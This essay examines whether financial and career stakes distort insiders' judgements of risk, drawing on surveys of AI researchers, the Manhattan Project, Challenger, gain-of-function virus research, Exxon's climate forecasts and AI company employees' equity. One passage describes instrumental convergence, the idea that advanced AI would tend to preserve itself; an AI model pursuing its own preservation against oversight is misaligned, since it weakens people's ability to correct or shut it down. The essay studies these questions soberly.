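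O'Donovan and colleagues thought their results supported the idea that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it. Their evidence is mostly that researchers have a wide range of opinions, but researchers can disagree even if each of them is sure. Most of those surveyed were also academics, who may be further from the most advanced systems than staff at the companies that build them.

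Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8 per cent, and sorted them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the survey.

| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
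| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were far more positive than the public, but also about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits. So people can be enthusiastic about a technology without believing it is safe. Similarly, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely both to want AI developed as quickly as possible and to name existential risk or the problem of controlling AI as their main worry.

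Field asked whether people who dismiss catastrophic risk know the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, about 10 per cent of whom replied, for a total of 111. The respondents rated their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
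| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to think that the risks are overstated, but less inclined to think that safety work wastes time or that we can always turn AI off. At most about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the 0.3-point gap on whether the risks are overstated is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, but there were only about ten safety researchers, and most had been on the same fellowship in Cambridge.

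The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. Field concluded that explaining these ideas more clearly might help, and if he is right, some researchers are unconcerned because they have never come across the arguments.

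People's views on AI risk could also affect how much they learn about it. Someone who finds a catastrophe implausible has little reason to read about it, and someone whose job depends on AI has a reason to avoid the subject. People who already feared AI are more likely to become safety researchers and so learn the field's vocabulary. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so either group could attribute the other's views to a lack of knowledge.

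Neither O'Donovan and colleagues nor Field separated staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, from other industry researchers. Someone at a small firm that uses AI to inspect crops may have much less at stake than an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic who owns valuable shares. The answers from 2024 are more than two years old. Response rates were also so low that people who dislike talking about AI's risks may be missing from both surveys.

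### What a gap between groups can show

A gap between industry and university scientists combines several effects. If their answers are on the same scale, it is roughly:

gap = self-selection + difference in knowledge + (distortion in industry − distortion in universities)

Comparing industry and university scientists cannot reveal a bias they share. The gap between them on the cancer statement in Canada was 16 points. Suppose self-selection accounts for 8 of those points and industry's greater experience of testing for the other 8. Any bias must then be equal in the two groups, but it could be zero, or both could be playing down the danger by 20 points.

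The *absence* of a gap between university and company AI researchers is hard to interpret. University researchers may benefit from an AI company's success without owning shares in it, because their grants, reputations and years of training may depend on AI being important and worthwhile. They may also hope to work for a company later. If they have such stakes, their agreement with company researchers is weak evidence that either group is impartial. Academics could also be biased toward overstating risks, since a toxicologist who discovers a new danger may find it easier to get funding. The gap between academic and industry toxicologists would then exaggerate the bias in industry.

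The pattern of answers can be more informative than the size of the gap. Motivated reasoning should distort answers most where the employer has most to lose, while a relaxed temperament should also affect answers about risks unrelated to the employer, such as sunbathing. The American and Canadian toxicologists' different treatment of tests that find cancer is therefore better evidence of motivated reasoning than a low average rating of risk. The British answers about alcohol and sunbathing suggest temperament or experience more than motivated reasoning.

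Even a large gap between groups is little help in predicting one person's opinion. In the American survey, 22 per cent of industry toxicologists accepted the cancer statement and about half of the academics did not, so guesses based on a toxicologist's employer would often be wrong.

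## How did scientists and engineers judge the dangers of bombs, rockets and viruses they worked on?

A survey records what people believe at one moment. Memoirs, memos and official reports from past projects can show how people's judgements changed during the work and what they did when their original reasons for doing it no longer applied.

### The atomic bomb after the German threat had gone

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had moral scruples about an atomic bomb before he began to work on one. In a passage from *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that Miller (2005) quotes, he recalled that he gradually "worked out a rationale". He reasoned that Germany might build a bomb, that only the threat of retaliation would then stop Hitler from using it, and that the Allies would never use theirs. Although Rotblat's statement that he had "convinced" himself sounds like rationalisation, his reason depended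 on the possibility of a German bomb, so events could prove it wrong.

In 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat was working at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was building the American atomic bomb. In an account excerpted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, according to The New York Review of Books, an American intelligence team entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a dossier accusing him of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

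Even Rotblat did not leave as soon as he had doubts. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical account, quotes him as saying he could see from the beginning that his presence was not really justified. He stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut.

Almost nobody else left for good, according to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, although the physicist Felix Bloch went very early. Rotblat's conversations with colleagues, some at the time and some much later, produced several reasons for staying:

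- Most often, they were curious to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Some thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would harm their careers.

Rotblat added that these people were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

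Of these reasons, only the argument about Japan is a belief that a wish could have distorted. It may have been sound, since Japan was still fighting. But it supported the same conclusion as the German threat had, and people who had joined because of Germany adopted it as that threat was disappearing. This fits both rationalisation and a reasonable response to a changing war. The other reasons do not require any false belief. A curious physicist can know exactly how dangerous a bomb is, and an employee who stays to protect his career may agree with a colleague who resigns.

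These are one man's recollections, 40 years later, of people who made the opposite choice to his. He did write, though, that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, also thought that curiosity came first. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a closed hearing on his loyalty and revoked his security clearance. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, which contains the full testimony, quotes him as saying that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He was explaining why government advisers had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb, and he said the same had happened with the atomic bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he confirmed under cross-examination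 that he had signed a 1949 statement that a hydrogen bomb "should never be produced", but by 1951 physicists had found a promising design.

Oppenheimer's remark suggests that the appeal of the technical problem affected his judgement, because a promising design is a good reason to drop the objection that the bomb might not work, but not the objection that nobody should build one. However, his questioners were holding his earlier opposition against him, so he had a reason to make his change of mind sound natural.

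### Dissent in Chicago

By early 1945 the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory was running out of work, while Los Alamos was working nonstop. In June, seven Chicago scientists led by the Nobel laureate James Franck wrote a secret report for the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for the work. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. It also rejected the argument that the bomb should be used because Congress would expect a return on the money already spent, since a country can keep a weapon in reserve for an extreme emergency.

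The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, predicted that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949. The report underestimated how soon more powerful bombs would be built. It said that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful.

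Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the Secretary was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, then advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July, 70 project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender first (Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer* reproduces part of it).

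Franck and colleagues objected to how the government might use the bomb, but not to building it. If no international agreement was possible, they wanted to keep the bomb secret so that the United States could build up a stockpile before the arms race began. They wrote their report before Hiroshima, so it is good evidence that some insiders understood the danger without the benefit of hindsight. It is weaker evidence about why scientists in Chicago objected more than those at Los Alamos. The Chicago scientists had more time to think and less work left, but their group also included Leo Szilard and others who were already worried.

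Many people on the Manhattan Project knew that the bomb was extremely dangerous, so the project is a poor example of people convincing themselves that a technology was safe. Those who knew the danger put off asking whether to continue, or left the question to someone else. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Day after Trinity* that his first reaction was fulfilment and his second was "What have we done?"

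### What were the odds of losing a space shuttle?

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed, and hot gas had leaked out. The physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos, served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

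Feynman found that people at NASA disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, calculated that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. People also disagreed about the main engines, which had worked properly on Challenger:

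| Who made the estimate | Chance per flight that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The managers were furthest from the hardware, and their funding depended on the shuttle's reputation. Either could explain their low figure. Distance from the hardware can't explain why Rocketdyne's engineers gave a figure about 33 times lower than Marshall's. Rocketdyne's engineers may have known the engines better, or working for the company that sold them may have influenced their estimate. These are only a few informal estimates, but their order is what we would expect from motivated reasoning.

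The engines' history did not support the lowest figures. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, though only three failures came in the second half of that time. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds per flight, that is about a 1 in 500 chance per engine per flight, not counting known but unsolved problems.

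Officials often treated earlier successes as evidence of safety. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was 79 per cent (0.99²⁴). If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance was almost 100 per cent. The 24 successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers'. Shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, or about one in 68 flights.

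### How the standards slipped

NASA had designed the O-rings not to erode at all, but hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, in one case through a third of the ring's radius. In tests, a ring did not fail until it was cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

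The standard for the engines' turbine blades slipped in several steps:

1. NASA first followed a rule that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the time it was approving. It later applied the rule to individual parts, since engineers kept replacing them.
2. America's aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure. Inspectors found cracks after 1,375 seconds, measured as running time at full power.
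3. NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, the time at which the cracks had appeared, and no longer at half the time that the samples had survived.
4. When someone objected that this removed the safety margin, the answer was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run for at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.
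5. Finally, some people argued that only a complete fracture was a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed.

Feynman wrote that "we have fooled ourselves". Each change to the standards had a reason, and the last might have been right, because cracks may always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But each change also let NASA keep flying. Feynman thought engineers often could not work fast enough to meet the original standards on schedule, so people altered them, "often with apparently logical arguments".

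The group responsible for the shuttle's flight software was under the same pressure but did not let its standards slip, so working for NASA did not make slipping standards inevitable. A separate team tested each program as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Feynman saw no sign that the group was gradually fooling itself, though managers had recently suggested cutting the tests.

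### The night before the launch

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Forecasters expected freezing weather. NASA managers objected on a conference call, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves. One told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later they came back and recommended launching.

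The engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had damaged O-rings, including all four launched below 65°F (18°C). If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven was about 1 in 250. But the discussion focused on the flights with damage, one of which had been on a warm day, and left out the many warm flights without damage. The people arguing for caution made this mistake too, so it was probably an honest error.

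In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued that people who worked on the boosters had come to accept damaged O-rings over several years. Each time they found damage, they explained it, approved the next flight and recorded their reasons, following NASA's rules. Damage that had once been alarming became normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the theory of "amoral calculation", in which managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. On her account, people at NASA thought they were following the rules and would not have seen the launch as reckless.

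The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their launch recommendation to accommodate a major customer, against the views of their own engineers.

Vaughan's account explains the years of reviews better, because people who are knowingly gambling have little reason to record the damage in detail. It explains the last half hour less well, because Thiokol's managers received no new test results during that time and the main change was that their customer was unhappy. That fits either motivated reasoning or giving in to pressure, and we can't tell which from their recommendation alone. Feynman was similarly undecided about NASA's managers. He suggested that they might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so little with their engineers.

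### Could a laboratory start a flu pandemic?

In 2011, researchers altered H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, so that it could spread between ferrets. They wanted to learn how dangerous viruses become able to spread between people, and used ferrets because flu affects them much as it does humans. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) recounts that newspapers reported a deliberately created doomsday virus and some scientists raised concerns. Publication stopped for a time, and in 2014 the United States paused funding for this kind of work, known as gain-of-function research. It has since lifted the pause.

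The two sides disagreed about how likely the virus was to escape. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two critics of the research, estimated the risk in 2014 from records of past accidents. They used an infection rate of about 0.2 per cent a year for each high-security laboratory, and a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would start a large outbreak. Multiplied together, these give a 0.01 to 0.12 per cent chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic in one year. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 1 to 11 per cent.

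The researchers who ran the experiments replied that critics had overstated the chance of an escape and ignored recent improvements in safety. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, put the risk far lower because he thought his laboratory's precautions made the record of older accidents a poor guide. If better precautions made infections a hundred times less likely, the chance of a pandemic in the same example would fall to between 0.01 and 0.12 per cent.

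Experts can reasonably disagree about which past laboratories to count, but what they hope to find can easily influence that choice and therefore their estimate, as with the engineer's choice of comparison for her shutdown system. Fouchier's research depended on people accepting that it was safe. His critics had less to lose if it stopped, but they had staked their reputations on the danger.

A virus is too unlikely to escape in any one year for people to learn which side is right by waiting, but researchers could test for bias by asking both sides to judge the risk at laboratories with the names removed. Someone who ignores old accident records because of his own laboratory's precautions should also ignore them for a rival laboratory with the same precautions.

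### Why some scientists avoid the subject

Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers, roughly half in AI and half in biotechnology, about global catastrophic risks and how to govern them. Most worked in the United States, and many were senior. Nathan and Hyams chose them for the range of their views, not as a representative sample, so the interviews can suggest motives but cannot show how common those motives are.

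Many of the researchers described a strong interest in finding out how things work and building them, which can leave little interest in policy. Nathan and Hyams call this an engineering mindset. One senior AI researcher said he would prefer not to think about policy because he found it "boring and distressing". Boredom would explain his neglect of policy without any bias, but distress is closer to the motive of people who refuse a test for Huntington's disease.

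Another interviewee thought the pleasure of discovery was so strong that scientists would find some reason to continue any research, however dangerous. This resembles Oppenheimer's remark and describes a motive other than money. Others emphasised incentives. Several said technical work paid best, and one described people interested in policy leaving Washington for better-paid research in California.

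Interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions, saying that they had opinions about policy but their colleagues did not. They also tended to criticise neighbouring fields more than their own. One researcher, used to safety rules for making DNA, was amazed that people designing new proteins had none. Interviewees were generally positive about academic incentives. When pressed for reforms, a senior academic who also worked with industry suggested regulating big technology companies.

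This could be bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. Nathan and Hyams suggested two other explanations: scientists may care more about policy than they admit to each other, or the people who agree to such an interview may really be exceptional. Whatever the reason, people who criticise only other scientists' work have little influence over it, while the people who could change it early are paying less attention.

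### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon's scientists had a conflict of interest when they forecast global warming, since their employer sold oil, but most of their forecasts were accurate. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the projections were for about 0.2°C of warming per decade. According to a conference summary of the study, they were at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government models.

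The company's leaders gave the public a different impression. In 1999 Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said that projections were "based on completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation" (Fortune, 2023). In 2013 his successor called climate models "not competent". In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran also accused the company of exaggerating uncertainty and pretending not to know when warming would be measurable.

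Exxon's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that people who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong. He said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to about 150 papers, more than 50 of them in peer-reviewed journals (Scientific American). He also said critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign (Michigan Public, 2023). Exxon won a case tried in New York in 2019, in which the state alleged that the company had misled investors about the costs of climate change.

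The publications are evidence against the claim that Exxon kept its science secret, but they do not explain why its chief executive dismissed models that its own scientists were using successfully. His statement is harder to defend if the company's understanding had advanced as quickly as the wider field's.

Supran and colleagues were not neutral either. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which had publicly criticised Exxon, provided part of their funding, and two of them had already published work accusing the company of misleading the public. But anyone can compare Exxon's projections with later temperatures, so the researchers' motives matter less for judging the accuracy of those projections than for judging the accusation of deceit.

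The scientists' beliefs do not seem to have followed their employer's interests, possibly because the company needed accurate forecasts to plan, even if accurate public statements would have cost it money. The gap between the forecasts and the statements therefore suggests deception more than self-deception, but it does not prove that Raymond was lying. He may not have read the forecasts, or may have persuaded himself that they were too uncertain to rely on. To show that he lied, his critics would need something like a private memo in which he accepted the forecasts.

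### When insiders raise the alarm

Insiders knew a great deal about the danger in all four cases, and ignorance is seldom the best explanation for what went wrong. Where their judgement seems to have been distorted, it was usually their judgement about what to do about the facts, except in Exxon's public statements. Some scientists changed their reason for building a bomb from Germany to Japan. NASA changed what it counted as a failed turbine blade. Such changes can leave dated records, so an investigator can check whether someone changed the standard only after an unwelcome result.

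But studying only disasters can make these changes look more dangerous than they are. Suppose people relax a safety standard in 400 of 1,000 projects, and ten of those 400 end in disaster, compared with five of the other 600. An investigator who studies only the 15 disasters will find a relaxed standard in two-thirds of them, but miss the 390 projects where people relaxed a standard without a disaster. In this example, relaxing a standard triples the risk, but she can't calculate that without studying the successes too.

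Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After Challenger, it is easy to remember the engineers who opposed the launch and forget the times when someone raised a concern, NASA flew anyway and the crew came home. The best protection is to rely on what people wrote before the outcome, such as the Franck Report or Exxon's forecasts. Feynman wrote his appendix after the accident, but many of the records he used were from before it.

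In at least one case, scientists warned about the dangers of their own work and paused it. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the resulting microbes might spread disease. Paul Berg postponed one of his own experiments, and in 1974 he and several colleagues publicly asked researchers to pause certain kinds of work. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous should wait.

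Asilomar shows that scientists with careers at stake can take a danger seriously before anyone is hurt. But the scientists there gave up fairly little, because most of the work stopped for less than a year and few of them had a company or a product to protect. They also had a selfish reason to act, since their own rules might prevent stricter laws. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees tended to think a similar agreement was unlikely today. One pointed out that private companies now drive the rules on making DNA, whereas academics had organised Asilomar.

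The feared epidemics never came. One interviewee thought biologists had concluded from this that "there was nothing to worry about". Thousands of laboratories have used the technique for decades, so for the experiments biologists went on to do, that conclusion has far better support than NASA's confidence had after 24 flights. But this record provides little evidence about the risk of an experiment designed to make a deadly flu virus spread more easily.

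## What do people at AI companies stand to gain, and how do they describe its effect on them?

Unlike most of the biologists at Asilomar, many employees of frontier AI companies own part of the company that sells their work. In November 2026, the stakes held by employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a public market price.

### What the staff own

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and raised a record $81.3 billion. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others have a right to but do not yet hold. Trading began the next day. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the share price's later low and high, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives the price at which some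 staff could sell privately in April.

| 2026 | Share price | Value of 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| April, private sale | $25.91 | $2.6 million |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $8.3 million |
| 19 November, first day's close | $97.17 | $9.7 million |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $7.4 million |
| 3 December, highest price | $122.18 | $12.2 million |

CNA put the company's value at about $1.63 trillion on 3 December, but that figure is based on fewer shares than the $1.5 trillion one. With the larger share count, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion.

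An employee with 100,000 shares gained almost $5 million in eight days. A confidential survey at the start and end of that period could have tested whether her private estimate of the danger fell as her shares rose in value, although news about AI may also have moved the share price.

Most staff hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's outstanding options on 30 June were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to use them, which averaged $2.89 a share. An equal split among the 5,300 people who worked there in September would give each about $18.5 million, or 46 years' pay at $400,000 a year. The real distribution must be very unequal, because Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. It did not disclose what individuals hold.

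About half of that value was in options that had not yet vested, which gives employees a reason to stay. Salaries are also high. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reported base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade.

Employees cannot sell all their shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's first results. After that, they have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many employees have to set these plans at least 60 days ahead. The founders have to keep most of their shares for up to a year.

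These rules make insider trading harder, but they also mean that employees still hold their stake while they make decisions about safety. The rules make an employee's trades a weaker sign of what she believes, because she cannot sell at once if she suddenly becomes afraid, and a sale that does go through reflects a plan she made months earlier.

OpenAI's shares had no public price in September. Your AI Reference (2026) gives its valuation in March 2026 as $852 billion, after it raised $122 billion. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed for a listing. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* says that in mid-September both companies tentatively planned to list as soon as the end of the year.

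### What a pledge changes

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the company calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, as Canelakes reported. If the founders keep their pledges, they will still hold shares worth $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average.

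The founders also seem to have cashed out some of their shares already. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing. Seven sales of that size come to 23.65 million shares, exactly the number that existing shareholders sold. At $83 a share, each founder would have received about $280 million before tax and costs, enough to be rich even if the company fails.

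Employees who pledge to donate shares gain less personally from a higher share price, but they may still want the price to rise so that their chosen causes get more. Anthropic gives them more reason to want this by matching their pledges with more shares, and about half its staff take part. It donates three shares for each one an early employee pledges, on up to half of their holding, and one for each share a later employee pledges.

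Suppose an employee pledges a fraction f of her shares, the company adds m shares for each one she pledges, and she values a donated dollar at c times a dollar she keeps. When her original holding rises by a dollar, the rise is worth this much to her:

(1 − f) + f(1 + m)c

If f is 0.5 and m is 3, this becomes 0.5 + 2c.

| Value she puts on a donated dollar | No pledge | Half pledged, no match | Half pledged, three-for-one match |
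|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $0.25 | $1.00 | $0.63 | $1.00 |
| $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.50 |

After the pledge, an employee who cares only about her own wealth has half as much at stake in the price. One who values a donated dollar at more than 25 cents has more at stake than before, because her donation is matched. The table is based on the assumptions that she would otherwise have kept everything and that all wishes are equally likely to distort judgement. But a wish to fund global health may distort her judgement more than a wish for a bigger house, because she has less reason to be suspicious of it.

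The company has also linked its own giving to its share price. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the total, into a charitable fund, and its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. According to Canelakes, the first such increase would come at about $124.50 a share. The price came within $2.32 of that on 3 December.

### An argument about one employee's shares

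In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if his shares lost their value, but he accepted that the shares might still distort his incentives.

A commenter asked why Carlsmith was taking shares at all, since his job might include judging whether a model was safe to train or release. The commenter thought a basic precaution was to make sure Carlsmith would not lose a fortune by judging a model unsafe.

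Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Shares could bias his beliefs about safety, and even if his beliefs were accurate, a decision that is good for him as a shareholder may be bad for everyone else. Refusing the shares would help with both problems, though he pointed out that someone paid only in cash might also keep quiet to protect her salary. He weighed the benefits of refusing against what he could donate if he accepted, and against his own freedom, security and family. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

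Another Anthropic employee, who had made a binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity, wrote that his equity had very little effect on his decisions. He gave several reasons:

- He had found it easy to give up half of the money.
- When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he did not notice himself thinking about his shares.
- If he cared much about his wealth, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes.
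- Colleagues with similar values held far more shares than he did, so he would want the company to do well for charity's sake even if he owned none.

He thought his friends, his colleagues and his high-status job distorted his views far more, and guessed that living in San Francisco or Berkeley mattered at least ten times as much as equity.

Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Kunda called this the illusion of objectivity, and it makes the employee's second reason weak evidence. His remark about taxes is better evidence because it concerns what he does, but people can be careless with money and still dislike losing it. He conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

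His claim about friends and colleagues is plausible, since the debaters and Bénabou's model both suggest that people can reach convenient beliefs without being paid to. But the shares still deserve attention, because a company can change how it pays people more easily than whom they live with. The two influences may also reinforce each other, since at Anthropic many of an employee's friends own the same shares.

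Others in the discussion saw an advantage in holding shares. An employee who argues for a costly safety measure can tell colleagues that she will lose money too, and they may trust her argument more for it. But holding shares would not improve her judgement when she decides that such a measure is unnecessary.

### Looking back, and giving something up

People who have changed their minds have less to protect when they describe their earlier reasoning. When Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He had also thought that AI more capable than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, said in 2024 that he had long known the arguments about catastrophic risk without taking them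 seriously. He thought researchers find it hard to accept that their own work may do harm.

Bengio spent most of his career at a university, so his account suggests that he was protecting his self-image more than the value of any shares. But he and Hinton were both explaining their past views after changing their minds, and people who have come to believe in a danger may judge their earlier calm too harshly. Hinton's distant date was also a common estimate among experts at the time, and many of them may have reached it honestly.

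Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than talking about it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign exit terms that would have stopped him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and he kept the shares. He did not know this would happen when he refused, so his choice still shows that he was willing to lose them.

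Jacob Coxon worked for about three years on the main stage of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff have to stay six months before any shares vest. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

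Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. The political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford University why he had not given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, according to NDTV. He agreed that it was blood money and said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything.

Reich suggested that the shares weakened Coxon's credibility. They do show that he is willing to profit from a company he calls reckless. But OpenAI's shares would probably fall if governments took his warning seriously, which gives him a financial reason not to warn them. He does have reasons to stand by what he said, such as the attention it brought him and the wish to justify his resignation. But he has said publicly that he is not sure he was right to leave, and that he might go back.

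The evidence from people who stay usually involves less sacrifice. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade. He is likely to face decisions about whether to delay a release or run one more test, and their effect on anyone's survival is uncertain enough to argue about.

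Many others agree with at least part of Coxon's warning. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article based on interviews with a dozen employees of several companies, quotes an Anthropic employee's message to colleagues after he resigned: "It's what we've all been saying." Some employees urged executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and encouraged people still in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage. These employees risk annoying their managers, but they keep their salaries and shares, and acting as a group gives them some protection.

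### Why do people who see the danger keep building?

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Three days later Andreas Kirsch, of Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried it would "kill us all". Anthropic itself warned investors about catastrophic or existential risks. These insiders are saying the opposite of what their shares would lead them to say. If money distorts their judgement, it must do so somewhere other than in the headline number. (Some critics suspect that the warnings are themselves a kind of marketing, which is a separate question.)

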